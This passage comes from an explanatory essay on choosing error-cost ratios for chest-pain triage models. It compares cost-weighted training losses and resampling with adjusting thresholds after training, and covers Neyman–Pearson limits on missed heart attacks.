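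A newer experiment gives a much lower ratio. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, analysed choices by 1,018 people in Britain. On average, participants gave one more false negative about the same weight as 11 more false positives, and one more death the same weight as well over 100 more false positives. The low figure for false negatives makes sense because the experiment listed deaths separately, so participants were weighing only the delay and false reassurance.

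Even this average describes few participants. About two-thirds wanted screening so strongly that the model predicts they would choose it even if it had harms and no benefits. Only about a quarter weighed the harms against the benefits. Members of the public who helped design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out.

### Fear of lawsuits

A missed heart attack can also lead to a lawsuit against the doctor. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, missed acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, is a leading cause of legal action against American emergency clinicians, and payouts are typically above $100,000. If a miss harms the patient 49 times as much as an unnecessary test, and the doctor gives the threat of a lawsuit the same weight as that harm, the doctor will act on a cost ratio of 98 and test anyone with a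 risk above about 1%.

To estimate how legal and professional concerns affect admissions, Brooker, Hastings and colleagues (2015) surveyed doctors who had just decided to admit a patient for possible acute coronary syndrome (*The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates*). In 30% of the 259 completed surveys, the doctors said they would not have admitted the patient if there had been no legal risk. In 29%, they said they would not have admitted the patient if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been accepted.

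The doctors were answering a hypothetical question, and they may find it easy to blame lawyers for their own caution. If their answers are right, an accepted miss rate would reduce admissions about as much as abolishing legal risk. ACEP published such a rate three years later, yet half of the clinicians in the 2021 survey still wanted a risk of 0.1% or less. One reason may be that doctors doubt a policy would protect them in court.

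A hospital choosing a cost ratio for a model should probably leave out the cost of lawsuits. A payout compensates the patient for harm that the ratio already includes, so adding it would count part of that harm twice. A model trained to imitate doctors' decisions to admit patients would also copy the effect of their fear of lawsuits on those decisions.

### The harm of false alarms

Doctors who accept only a 0.01% or 0.1% risk seem to treat admission as nearly harmless. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable error that contributes to their death. That is 0.6%, several times the risk these doctors accept. But the estimate covers all hospital patients, and most people admitted with mild chest pain are much less ill.

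An earlier study by Weinstock's group is more relevant. Among 7,266 chest pain patients admitted after two normal troponin tests and with reassuring ECGs and vital signs, four (0.06%) had a life-threatening event in hospital. Hospital care may have caused some of these events, judging by the descriptions in MDedge. One patient had a heart attack around the time of a procedure, another had one during a stress test, and a third had a cardiac arrest after being given nitroglycerin. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, but when the risk is this low, even rare complications of hospital care could outweigh the benefit of admission.

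False alarms also harm people other than the patient. The best figures on how common they are come from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). The index is a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that nurses use to sort arriving patients in over 70% of American emergency departments. The study compared the levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5.3 million visits to 21 departments in California. It counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if that patient later needed, say, help with breathing, and as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests and X-rays.

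By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. That is almost nine over-triaged patients for each under-triaged one, but it isn't the nurses' cost ratio, which is how many more over-triaged patients they would accept to avoid under-triaging one. The over-triage also didn't make patients much safer, since nurses put only 66% of those who needed critical treatment in the top two levels. Changing the cutoff reduces one error by increasing the other, but better information at the desk could reduce both.

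Sax and colleagues considered only about a third of the under-triage and a quarter of the over-triage meaningful. They judged the errors in hindsight and didn't measure what happened to the patients afterwards.

### When beds and staff are short

Each extra false alarm does more harm than the last because waiting times rise faster and faster as a department fills up. Suppose one doctor does all the work-ups, which take half an hour on average but vary a lot, and patients arrive at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait in minutes is

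$$W = 30 \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $u$ is the share of the time the doctor is busy. If extra false alarms raise $u$ from 50% to 60%, the average wait rises from 30 to 45 minutes. If they raise it from 80% to 90%, it rises from 120 to 270 minutes. The same amount of extra work adds ten times as much delay, and some of the people waiting may be having a heart attack.

A hospital can include this in the threshold. Suppose a missed ACS costs 49 units and an unneeded work-up costs 1, as before, and each work-up also does $d$ units of harm to other patients by making them wait. Because the delay is the same whether or not the patient being tested has ACS, it adds $d$ to the cost of a false positive and subtracts $d$ from the cost of a false negative, which gives a threshold of $(1+d)/50$. On a quiet night, $d$ is close to zero and the threshold is about 2%. If crowding raises $d$ to 2, the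 threshold is 6%.

This means a patient with a 4% risk would get a work-up on a quiet Tuesday and go home on a busy Saturday. That seems unfair, but with a fixed threshold, the Saturday work-up would take a slot from someone else in the queue, possibly at higher risk. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that a system with limited capacity has to sort patients somehow, and that refusing to would favour whoever came first or shouted loudest.

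Staff attention is limited too. The Stockholm model for fully blocked arteries raised about 20 false alarms for each blockage it found. If a cardiologist spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding one blockage takes more than three hours. A cardiologist who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may also check the next alarm less carefully and miss a heart attack.

### Who bears the errors

The patient bears nearly all the medical harm of a missed heart attack. A false alarm harms the patient, the other people waiting and whoever pays the bill, while the hospital may earn money from the extra tests. After ACEP Now explained the choice of a 2% miss rate, a doctor named Jerry Jones asked in a comment for whom a lower rate would be worthwhile, "the patient or the insurance companies?"

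The errors also fall unequally on patients. After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients, and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage. Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than white women, and a 9.9% higher risk of over-triage.

Under-triage and over-triage were both more common for Black patients, which suggests that the nurses judged their needs less accurately. If the only difference had been that nurses required stronger signs of illness before giving Black patients an urgent level, over-triage should have been less common for them. A different cost ratio wouldn't make the nurses' judgments more accurate.

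The study may also understate the problem, because it infers what patients needed from the care they received. If doctors order fewer tests for a Black patient than for an equally ill white patient, the Black patient may look over-triaged even when the triage level was right. The algorithm that predicted health care costs had the same flaw.

Such gaps do not appear everywhere. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, an analysis of 74,564 children's emergency visits for mental and behavioural health, reports under-triage in 8.3% of visits by Black children and 8.5% of visits by white children.

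### One ratio or many

A single ratio for everybody is easy to check, and it prevents staff from quietly setting a higher bar for patients they find difficult. It also lets people outside the hospital help choose it. Harskamp and colleagues argue that science can't determine how many referrals one missed case is worth, and that the discussion should include people outside medicine. Boone and colleagues leave open whose values should count. Clinicians know more about the consequences of tests, but the public undergoes the tests and pays for them.

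The case for individual ratios is that the same error harms some patients more than others, and that patients want different things. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Survey Finds Older Cardiac Patients Have Different Goals, Lower Risk Tolerance* describes such differences among 628 people with acute coronary syndrome.

Medical differences such as kidney disease are easier to include in the cost ratio than personal values, because doctors can estimate them and apply the same rule to everyone. If a patient's ratio changes tenfold with the wording of a question, the decisions of a model that used it would depend mostly on the wording. A patient's own ratio also leaves out the effects on other patients waiting for care.

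But that last objection applies only to patients who want more testing than the standard threshold would give them. A patient who wants less can decline the work-up, which frees a bed. Hospitals could therefore let patients opt out freely and be stricter about requests for extra tests when the department is full.

Most decisions don't require an exact ratio. With any ratio from 49 to 999, the woman of 55 should have the work-up if her risk is 5% and go home if it is 0.05%. The choice of ratio matters only for patients with a risk between 0.1% and 2%. In Kline's 2005 study, the matching program put about a quarter of patients below 2%, so the choice could change the decision for at most that share. When a patient's risk is between 0.1% and 2%, a doctor could explain it and let the patient choose, if a bed is available.

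## Putting error costs into the training loss

Once a hospital has chosen a cost ratio, developers can apply it after training, by moving the decision threshold, or during training, by changing the loss (cost-weighted training). When researchers have compared the two methods on equal terms, cost-weighted training has rarely worked better and in some experiments did worse, even though it could let a model concentrate on the errors that do the most harm.

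### Weights on the positive cases

The simplest method multiplies the loss of every patient who has the condition by a weight $w$:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w\,y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\Big]$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's output for patient $i$. During training, a missed heart attack changes the model $w$ times as much as under the ordinary loss.

To work out what an ideal model would learn, take a large group of patients who all have the true risk $p$. Their average loss is $-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest when

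$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

In other words, the weight multiplies each patient's odds by $w$. With $w=49$, the outputs are:

| True risk | Output of an ideal weighted model |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 92% |

A hospital that uses this weighted model with a cutoff of 50% sends home the same patients as one that uses an ideal unweighted model with a cutoff of 2%. In the ideal case, weighting the loss has the same effect as moving the cutoff.

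The difference is that nobody can read the weighted output as a risk. A woman with a 5% risk of ACS who hears "72%" may agree to a catheterisation that she would otherwise refuse. And if the hospital applies its 2% threshold to the weighted output, it will work up everyone whose true risk is above 0.04%. To recover the risk, the developer can reverse the formula:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

Autor and colleagues derive a version of this correction for any number of diagnoses. It is exact only if the model has learned the weighted probabilities correctly, so the developer still has to check its calibration.

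Weighting also ties the model to one cost ratio. If crowding raises a department's threshold from 2% to 6%, a team with an unweighted model only has to change the threshold, while a team with a weighted model has to convert the outputs before applying the new threshold, or retrain the model.

### Copying or discarding patients

Developers can get a similar effect by changing the training data. In oversampling, they copy the records of patients who have the condition. Including each heart attack patient's record 49 times has the same effect, on average, as giving it a weight of 49. In undersampling, they discard some of the records of patients who don't have the condition. They can also use SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones who have the condition.

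Most developers who resample are trying to correct class imbalance, where one answer is much rarer than the other. They usually aim for equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which is equivalent to weighting each positive case by the odds against the condition. The weight is about 8 if 11% of patients have the condition, and about 330 if 0.3% do. Because these weights depend only on how rare the condition is, a rare condition that is harmless to miss can get a larger weight than a common one that is deadly.

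Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested balancing on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by each of the three methods, then tested all of them on new data with the natural mix of patients. One dataset came from a Danish study of 4,407 people with new chest pain, 11.1% of whom had a significantly narrowed coronary artery. These are the results for a logistic regression:

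| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.05 |
| Oversampled | 0.76 | 0.201 | −2.08 |
| Undersampled | 0.75 | 0.212 | −2.12 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.198 | −2.05 |

The calibration intercept is roughly the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to match patients' actual outcomes, so a negative value means the model overestimates risk. Balancing this dataset multiplies the odds by 8, so the weighting formula predicts an intercept of about −2.08, the negative of the natural logarithm of 8. A doctor who treated the balanced model's outputs as actual risks would be worse off than with no model, since giving every patient the average risk of 11.1% yields a better Brier score, 0.099.

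The other datasets gave similar results. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Undersampling was especially harmful when there were few positive cases. In a study of 5,636 people with early signs of diabetes, about 3% died of heart disease, so a balanced set contained only a few hundred people, and the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The one clear gain was for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened another measure of ranking.

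Simulations agree with these results. According to Andersen and colleagues, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that balancing made logistic regression greatly overestimate risk without improving its ranking of patients. Later simulations by Carriero and colleagues extended this finding to other kinds of model and found that recalibration could not fully repair the damage. Andersen and colleagues didn't test recalibration thoroughly, and they tried only equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so a milder correction might do less harm.

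### Focal loss and tables of costs

Focal loss is a popular alternative that gives less weight to cases the model already gets right. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the loss for one case is

$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\ln p_t$$

With the common choice $\gamma=2$, a heart attack that the model rated at 95% keeps only 0.25% of its ordinary loss, while one that it rated at 5% keeps 90%. Focal loss weights a false alarm of the same size in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. It also pulls predictions towards 50%. Minimising the average loss for a group of patients, as above, gives an output of 25% when the true risk is 5% and 75% when it is 95%. Real neural networks are often overconfident, so this pull can partly offset their overconfidence and improve calibration.

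When there are several diagnoses, a single weight per diagnosis can't express that some wrong answers are worse than others. Autor and colleagues therefore use a full table of values. If $u(k,y)$ is the value of answering $k$ when the truth is $y$, the loss for one case is

$$-\sum_k u(k,y)\ln q_k$$

An ideal model's output for each answer is then proportional to that answer's expected value. Here is an invented table for a skin lesion:

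| | Answer: melanoma | Answer: basal cell carcinoma | Answer: mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has melanoma | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Patient has basal cell carcinoma | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient has a mole | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the lesion is a melanoma, the answer "basal cell carcinoma" scores nearly as well as the correct one, since both lead to surgery. Suppose the true probabilities are 20% melanoma, 10% basal cell carcinoma and 70% mole. The expected values of the three answers are 2.2, 2.0 and 0.7, so the ideal outputs are 45%, 41% and 14%. A model trained with the ordinary loss would output 20%, 10% and 70%. A developer could then apply the same table to those probabilities and also choose "melanoma".

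### Training for a range of costs

Hospitals rarely know their cost ratio exactly. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, build this uncertainty into the loss. They describe the plausible costs by a probability distribution and train the model to make the average cost over that distribution small. Each cost ratio implies a threshold, so the distribution can equally describe thresholds. If the overall size of the costs is independent of their ratio, the slope of one case's loss with respect to the predicted probability $p$ is proportional to

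$$(p-y)\,p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set where the plausible thresholds lie. If $a=b=1$, all thresholds are equally likely and the loss is the squared error used in the Brier score. As $a$ and $b$ approach zero, the loss becomes cross-entropy. A hospital whose threshold is about 2% could choose $a=2$ and $b=98$.

Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, reports that the loss matching the costs used for evaluation was rarely the best one. The tests covered 63 versions of the loss and 99 cost distributions, using photographs blurred with noise to make the task harder. The best all-round choice was $a=b=25$, which concentrates on thresholds between about 36% and 64% and did well even for many unequal costs.

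This is probably because a loss matched to a low threshold gives the model very little to learn from. With $a=2$ and $b=98$, the loss's slope is practically zero when the model gives a healthy patient a 50% chance of disease, so training hardly corrects that mistake.

The $a=b=25$ loss also beat cross-entropy on ordinary measures such as accuracy, so its advantage was probably not specific to costs. Its results on medical images were mixed. For pneumonia on X-rays, it had a worse log loss than cross-entropy (0.99 against 0.86). On another set of chest X-rays, its log loss was lower than cross-entropy's, but its AUC was 0.51, little better than guessing.

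### Chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1

Autor and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two routes. They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or "no finding". About 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. They trained a neural network five times with each method. In cost-weighted training, the loss counted pneumonia 99 times as much as any other label. In adjustment after training, they used the ordinary loss and then applied the 99-to-1 weights to the model's probabilities, using the formula for $q$ above extended to several labels.

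They scored both models by the weighted loss on test images. This measure should favor the first model, which was trained to minimize it. They repeated the experiment with other diseases and with everyday photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the photographs, they gave the extra weight to the hardest category. The last two columns of the table give a score for correct classifications that uses the same weights. Lower losses and higher scores are better.

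| Label weighted 99 to 1 | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted after | Score, weighted training | Score, adjusted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
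| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjustment after training had a lower average loss than cost-weighted training every time. For pneumonia, even its worst run had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run of cost-weighted training (0.796). Adjustment after training also had the lower loss when the researchers weighted all the X-ray labels by their rarity (0.696 against 0.723).

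The differences in actual classifications were smaller, and the two methods tied for enlarged hearts and infiltration. The pneumonia score is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on only about 55 test images. For both methods, the researchers used the test images to choose the best point in each run and reported the results from that point, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

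For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also tried training with the ordinary loss and ignoring error costs altogether. This was the worst of the three options by both measures. In this experiment, applying the costs after training worked better than including them in the loss.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss. It determines which answer the model gives, based on the information it has about a patient, and how much further learning reduces the loss. Weighting corrects the choice of answer, but it also pushes most outputs close to 100%, where a better estimate of the risk hardly changes them.

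Suppose, for example, that a simple yes-or-no model learns to divide a group of patients into two halves with different risks. The table shows how much this reduces the group's average loss. As in the experiment, both losses are scaled to start from the same value, here for a condition that 0.3% of patients have.

| What the model learns | Reduction in ordinary loss | Reduction in loss weighted 99 to 1 |
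|---|---|---|
| To split a 30% risk into 10% and 50% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| To split a 10% risk into 5% and 15% | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| To split a 1% risk into 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |

Weighting cuts the reward for the first split to about a ninth but raises the reward for the last split by half. Only the last of the three splits changes a decision, because a cost ratio of 99 means a threshold of 1%. On this calculation alone, the weighted model should do better on the split that affects decisions. The explanation therefore needs a further assumption, such as that a network learns what pneumonia looks like from the clear cases and then uses this to recognise the faint ones.

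Another possible explanation is noise. The network learned from batches of 16 images, so only about one batch in 20 contained a case of pneumonia. In such a batch, that single image carried 87% of the total weight, so the network could easily learn features of the image that had nothing to do with pneumonia. Statisticians have long known that unnecessary weights make estimates less precise.

Autor and colleagues consider this statistical explanation but reject it as the main one. They argue that if it were, the ordinary model would have won even without adjustment, and it didn't. That argument isn't convincing, because unadjusted probabilities would do badly on a 99-to-1 score however precise they were. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

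For chest pain, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. In related work on a model that only classified X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, members of the same team found a statistically significant but small difference. Sending a patient home or ordering a work-up is also a choice between two options, so the disadvantage of cost-weighted training may be small there too.

### Training for net benefit

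A weight changes how much each kind of error counts, but the model is still trained to get every patient's probability right, including those far from the threshold. In *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025) suggested training instead for net benefit, which depends only on who ends up above the threshold, and expected this to help in some cases.

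The difficulty is that net benefit changes only when a patient crosses the threshold. A small change to the model usually moves nobody across, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Gorgels and colleagues replaced the sudden jump at the threshold $t$ with a gradual one:

$$\sigma NB=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(k(p_i-t)\big)\left[y_i-(1-y_i)\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a larger $k$ makes the rise steeper. This measure is called Smooth Net Benefit. Each model was trained first with the ordinary loss, then with Smooth Net Benefit as $k$ was raised from 1 to 4 to 10.

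Even at $k=10$, the formula is a crude approximation for a threshold as low as 2%. It counts a patient with a predicted risk of 0% as 45% treated and one at 4% as 55% treated. For one type of model, the researchers applied the smoothing to the log-odds, which separates low risks much better.

They tested the method on 3,781 people from the Framingham heart study, 630 of whom developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. The results for logistic regression were typical:

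| Threshold | Net benefit, ordinary loss | Net benefit, Smooth Net Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1271 | 0.1266 |
| 10% | 0.0967 | 0.0948 |
| 20% | 0.0515 | 0.0481 |

The ordinary loss did better at every threshold, but the differences are tiny. At the 10% threshold, the gap is equivalent to about two true positives per 1,000 people.

Gorgels and colleagues then used 44 public datasets, most of them not medical, and set thresholds according to how common the outcome was. They excluded comparisons in which both versions of logistic regression were nearly perfect or nearly useless, leaving 59. The table shows average net benefit as a share of the highest possible value.

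| Type of model | Ordinary loss | Smooth Net Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| Additive model (allows a curve for each measurement) | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 0.675 | 0.672 to 0.674 |

Only logistic regression improved, by 0.0096, and the confidence interval (−0.0001 to 0.0193) just includes zero. Smooth Net Benefit was clearly better in 19 of the 59 comparisons and clearly worse in 3. The gain disappeared when the researchers cut the training sets to a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

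Logistic regression tended to gain most from Smooth Net Benefit on datasets where XGBoost had a large advantage over it. This would be expected if the loss helps models that are too simple for the data. But switching to XGBoost with the ordinary loss raised net benefit by 0.108, about eleven times as much as changing the loss did.

### Studies that report fewer dangerous errors

Other researchers report large safety gains from asymmetric losses. In the skin lesion experiment described earlier, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates more than halved the number of missed malignant lesions. Their method multiplies the cross-entropy of a case by 20 if the model is currently calling a malignant lesion benign, by 5 if it is calling a benign lesion malignant, and by 1 otherwise. They compared it with several other losses:

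| Loss | Malignant lesions missed |
|---|---|
| Focal loss | 39.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 39.1% |
| Cross-entropy weighted by rarity | 25.7% |
| Their loss, penalties 20 and 5 | 18.2% |
| Their loss, penalties 20 and 1 | 3.6% |

The last version found nearly every malignant lesion because it called most lesions malignant. The researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary model with a lower threshold, which would also have missed fewer lesions and raised more false alarms. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the model learned anything from the new loss or the loss only moved its threshold.

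The jump in the penalties can also erase differences in risk between lesions. In a version with only two classes, training on a lesion with a true risk of 30% would push the model's output up whenever it was below 50% and down whenever it was above. An ideal model would therefore give about 50% to every lesion with a true risk between 5% and 83%, and no later adjustment could separate them.

The best evidence for this loss comes from images of prostate tissue. With one type of network, missed cancers fell from 9.1% to 6.2% while overall accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.3%. Moving a threshold usually improves one of these rates and worsens the other, although it can improve both if the threshold was badly placed. With a different network and the same images, missed cancers fell from 10.7% to 0.8%, but accuracy dropped from 71.1% to 57.8%.

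Pereira and Cordeiro (2026), in *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, weighted malignant cases 20 times as heavily as benign ones and deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. With correct labels, weighting reduced the missed malignant skin lesions from 114 to about 58 of 392, but raised false alarms from 204 to about 390. If a missed malignancy counts as 20 units of harm and a false alarm as one, total harm fell from 2,484 to about 1,550 units, only slightly below the 1,613 units from calling every lesion malignant without a model. The weighted model's AUC was slightly lower than the ordinary model's (0.890 against 0.897), which suggests that weighting moved the cutoff without improving how the model ranked lesions. A more elaborate training method with the same weights reduced harm to about 960 units, but it didn't improve the AUC either. Pereira and Cordeiro don't report how the ordinary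 models would have done at a threshold of 4.8%, which the 20-to-1 harm ratio implies.

Weighting made performance much worse when many labels were wrong. On images of bowel tissue with 40% of the labels flipped, it reduced the ordinary network's AUC from 0.92 to 0.65. About two thirds of the images labelled malignant were benign, and each of them counted 20 times. An ideal model trained on those labels would estimate a probability of at least 40% that any image is labelled malignant, and the weight would raise this to at least 93%, so the model would flag every image. Moving the threshold of an unweighted model to 4.8% would also flag every image, but a developer who saw that none of that model's predicted risks were below 40% would at least notice that something was wrong with the labels.

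In an older paper, *Optimizing Computer-Aided Diagnosis with Cost-Aware Deep Learning Models*, Patel, Wang and colleagues built the costs of errors into the last step of a neural network, where it converts its raw score into a probability. On breast tissue, this raised sensitivity from 90.4% to 95.8% but lowered specificity from 83.1% to 66.7%. They used a cutoff of 50% throughout, so they also didn't test the ordinary model with a lower one.

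Barata and colleagues did make this comparison in the skin cancer study described earlier, and the ordinary model with expert thresholds did about as well as the one trained on harm.

### When weighting can help

Cost-weighted training is most promising when the model has to be simple. A hospital may want a short score that doctors can check by hand, and such a score can't fit every level of risk equally well. Training it with the costs, or directly for net benefit, can improve its fit near the threshold if there are enough patients to learn from. If a more flexible model is acceptable, using one will probably help more.

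Weights can also add information that the label leaves out. Suppose the label is "heart attack", but the records show which patients had a fully blocked artery. The developer could give those patients a weight of 98 and other heart attacks a weight of 30. Suppose also that two patients each have a 1.5% risk of a heart attack. The first has a 1.2% risk of a full blockage and a 0.3% risk of a lesser heart attack, and the second has these risks the other way round. An ideal weighted model outputs 56% for the first and 40% for the second, so with a cutoff of 50% only the first gets the work-up. A model that predicted just "heart attack" would give both patients the same output. Separate labels would lead to the same decisions and show the doctor the risk of each outcome, but there may be too few full blockages to train on separately.

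In other cases the reason is practical. Some software returns only a yes or a no, so the developer has to include error costs during training. When a dataset has millions of records and very few positive cases, discarding most of the negative ones saves a great deal of computing, and the developer can convert the model's outputs back to risks afterwards.

In all these cases, the developer should also train an ordinary model on the same patients and use the same cost ratio to set its threshold. If the weighted model doesn't cause less harm than the ordinary one on new patients, the hospital gains nothing from it and loses a risk estimate that doctors could have explained to the patient.

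## Hard limits on missed cases and referral of uncertain cases

A hospital that can't agree on a cost ratio can instead set a limit on missed cases, such as 1% of heart attacks, and then minimize false alarms within that limit. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends this approach for diagnosis because some harms, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. But every limit implies a cost ratio, which may be far higher than anyone at the hospital would have chosen explicitly.

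### The cost ratio implied by a limit

Let $FNR$ be the share of patients with ACS whom the model misses, $FPR$ the share of patients without ACS whom it flags, and $\alpha$ the limit. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) gives the problem as

$$\min\; FPR \quad\text{subject to}\quad FNR \le \alpha$$

Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification because Neyman and Pearson solved the same problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. The solution is to flag patients in order of risk, highest first, until the share of cases missed falls to $\alpha$.

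The usual way to handle such a limit is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L} = FPR + \lambda\,(FNR-\alpha)$$

At the solution, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the false positive rate rises as the limit on missed cases falls. If $\lambda$ is 15, lowering the limit by 0.1 percentage points raises the false positive rate by about 1.5 points.

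Now compare this with the expected harm per patient when a share $\pi$ of patients have ACS:

$$\pi\,C_{FN}\,FNR + (1-\pi)\,C_{FP}\,FPR$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}$ leaves $FPR$ plus a multiple of $FNR$, just as in the Lagrangian. The same rule therefore minimises both if the multiples are equal, which means that

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \lambda\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, extend this result to any number of diagnoses. They search for multipliers whose implied misclassification costs produce a classifier that meets the limits. A single limit on missed cases can always be met by working up every patient, but when there are several limits, there may be no classifier that meets them all.

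A hypothetical blood test illustrates how large the implied ratio can get. Its results follow one bell curve in patients with ACS and another in patients without it, and the average is 2.5 standard deviations higher in those with ACS. The test's AUC is 0.96, which is very good.

| Limit on share of ACS missed | Patients without ACS who get a work-up | Implied cost ratio if 10% have ACS | Implied cost ratio if 2% have ACS |
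|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 24 | 130 |
| 2% | 33% | 67 | 370 |
| 1% | 43% | 130 | 720 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 250 | 1,350 |
| 0.1% | 72% | 900 | 4,900 |

The last two columns differ only in how common ACS is. Missing a case is no worse for the patient where ACS is rare, but under the same limit the hospital accepts more than five times as many false alarms to prevent each missed case.

If a hospital fixes the cost ratio instead, the share of cases it misses changes with how common the disease is. With a ratio of 49, the best cutoff misses 2.7% of cases if 10% of patients have ACS, and 10.6% if 2% do. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) treats this kind of change as a reason to prefer limits. In its example, a rule that minimises total errors gets 26% of the important class wrong once that class is half as common as the other, while the rule with a limit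 stays at 5%. Whether the change is a fault depends on whether the hospital cares more about the share of cases missed or the number of people missed. In the blood test example, the share rises as ACS becomes rarer, but the number of people missed per 10,000 patients falls from 27 to 21.

### Choosing a cutoff that keeps to the limit

A developer never knows a model's true miss rate, only how many cases it missed in a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a procedure that works with any model that produces a score. For heart attacks, it goes like this:

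1. Split the heart attack patients at random into two halves, and set one half aside.
2. Train the model on the other half and on the patients without a heart attack.
3. Score the $n$ heart attack patients set aside, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Put the cutoff just above the $m$ lowest scores, so that the model misses $m$ of these patients. Use the largest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}\le 0.05$$

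The sum is the probability of missing $m$ or fewer of the $n$ patients if the true miss rate were exactly $\alpha$. If this probability is below 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated.

With 1,000 heart attacks set aside and a limit of 1%, $m$ is 4. If $m$ were 10, which is 1% of 1,000, the true miss rate would be above 1% about 58% of the time. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with a limit of 5%, and this simpler method exceeded the limit in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

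The smallest usable sample is the one in which the model may miss nobody. Setting $m=0$ gives $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| Limit on share missed | Heart attacks to set aside | Patients needed if 10% have a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,490 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

These patients are needed in addition to those used for training, and rarer conditions require many more ECGs. In the Stockholm data, only 0.3% of ECGs came from patients with a fully blocked artery, so a 1% limit for that group would take about 100,000 ECGs. With the minimum sample, the cutoff has to be low enough to catch the heart attack patient with the lowest risk score among the 299, so one unusual case can send thousands of people for a work-up.

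Checking a model against a limit on the miss rate among discharged patients, as in ACEP's policy, takes far less data. For a 1% limit, the 299 patients can be any that the model classes as safe to send home, and a busy department could reach that number within weeks. But when the condition is rare, a nearly useless model can meet such a limit, as the Swedish model based on medical history showed.

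### Ten of eleven heart attacks

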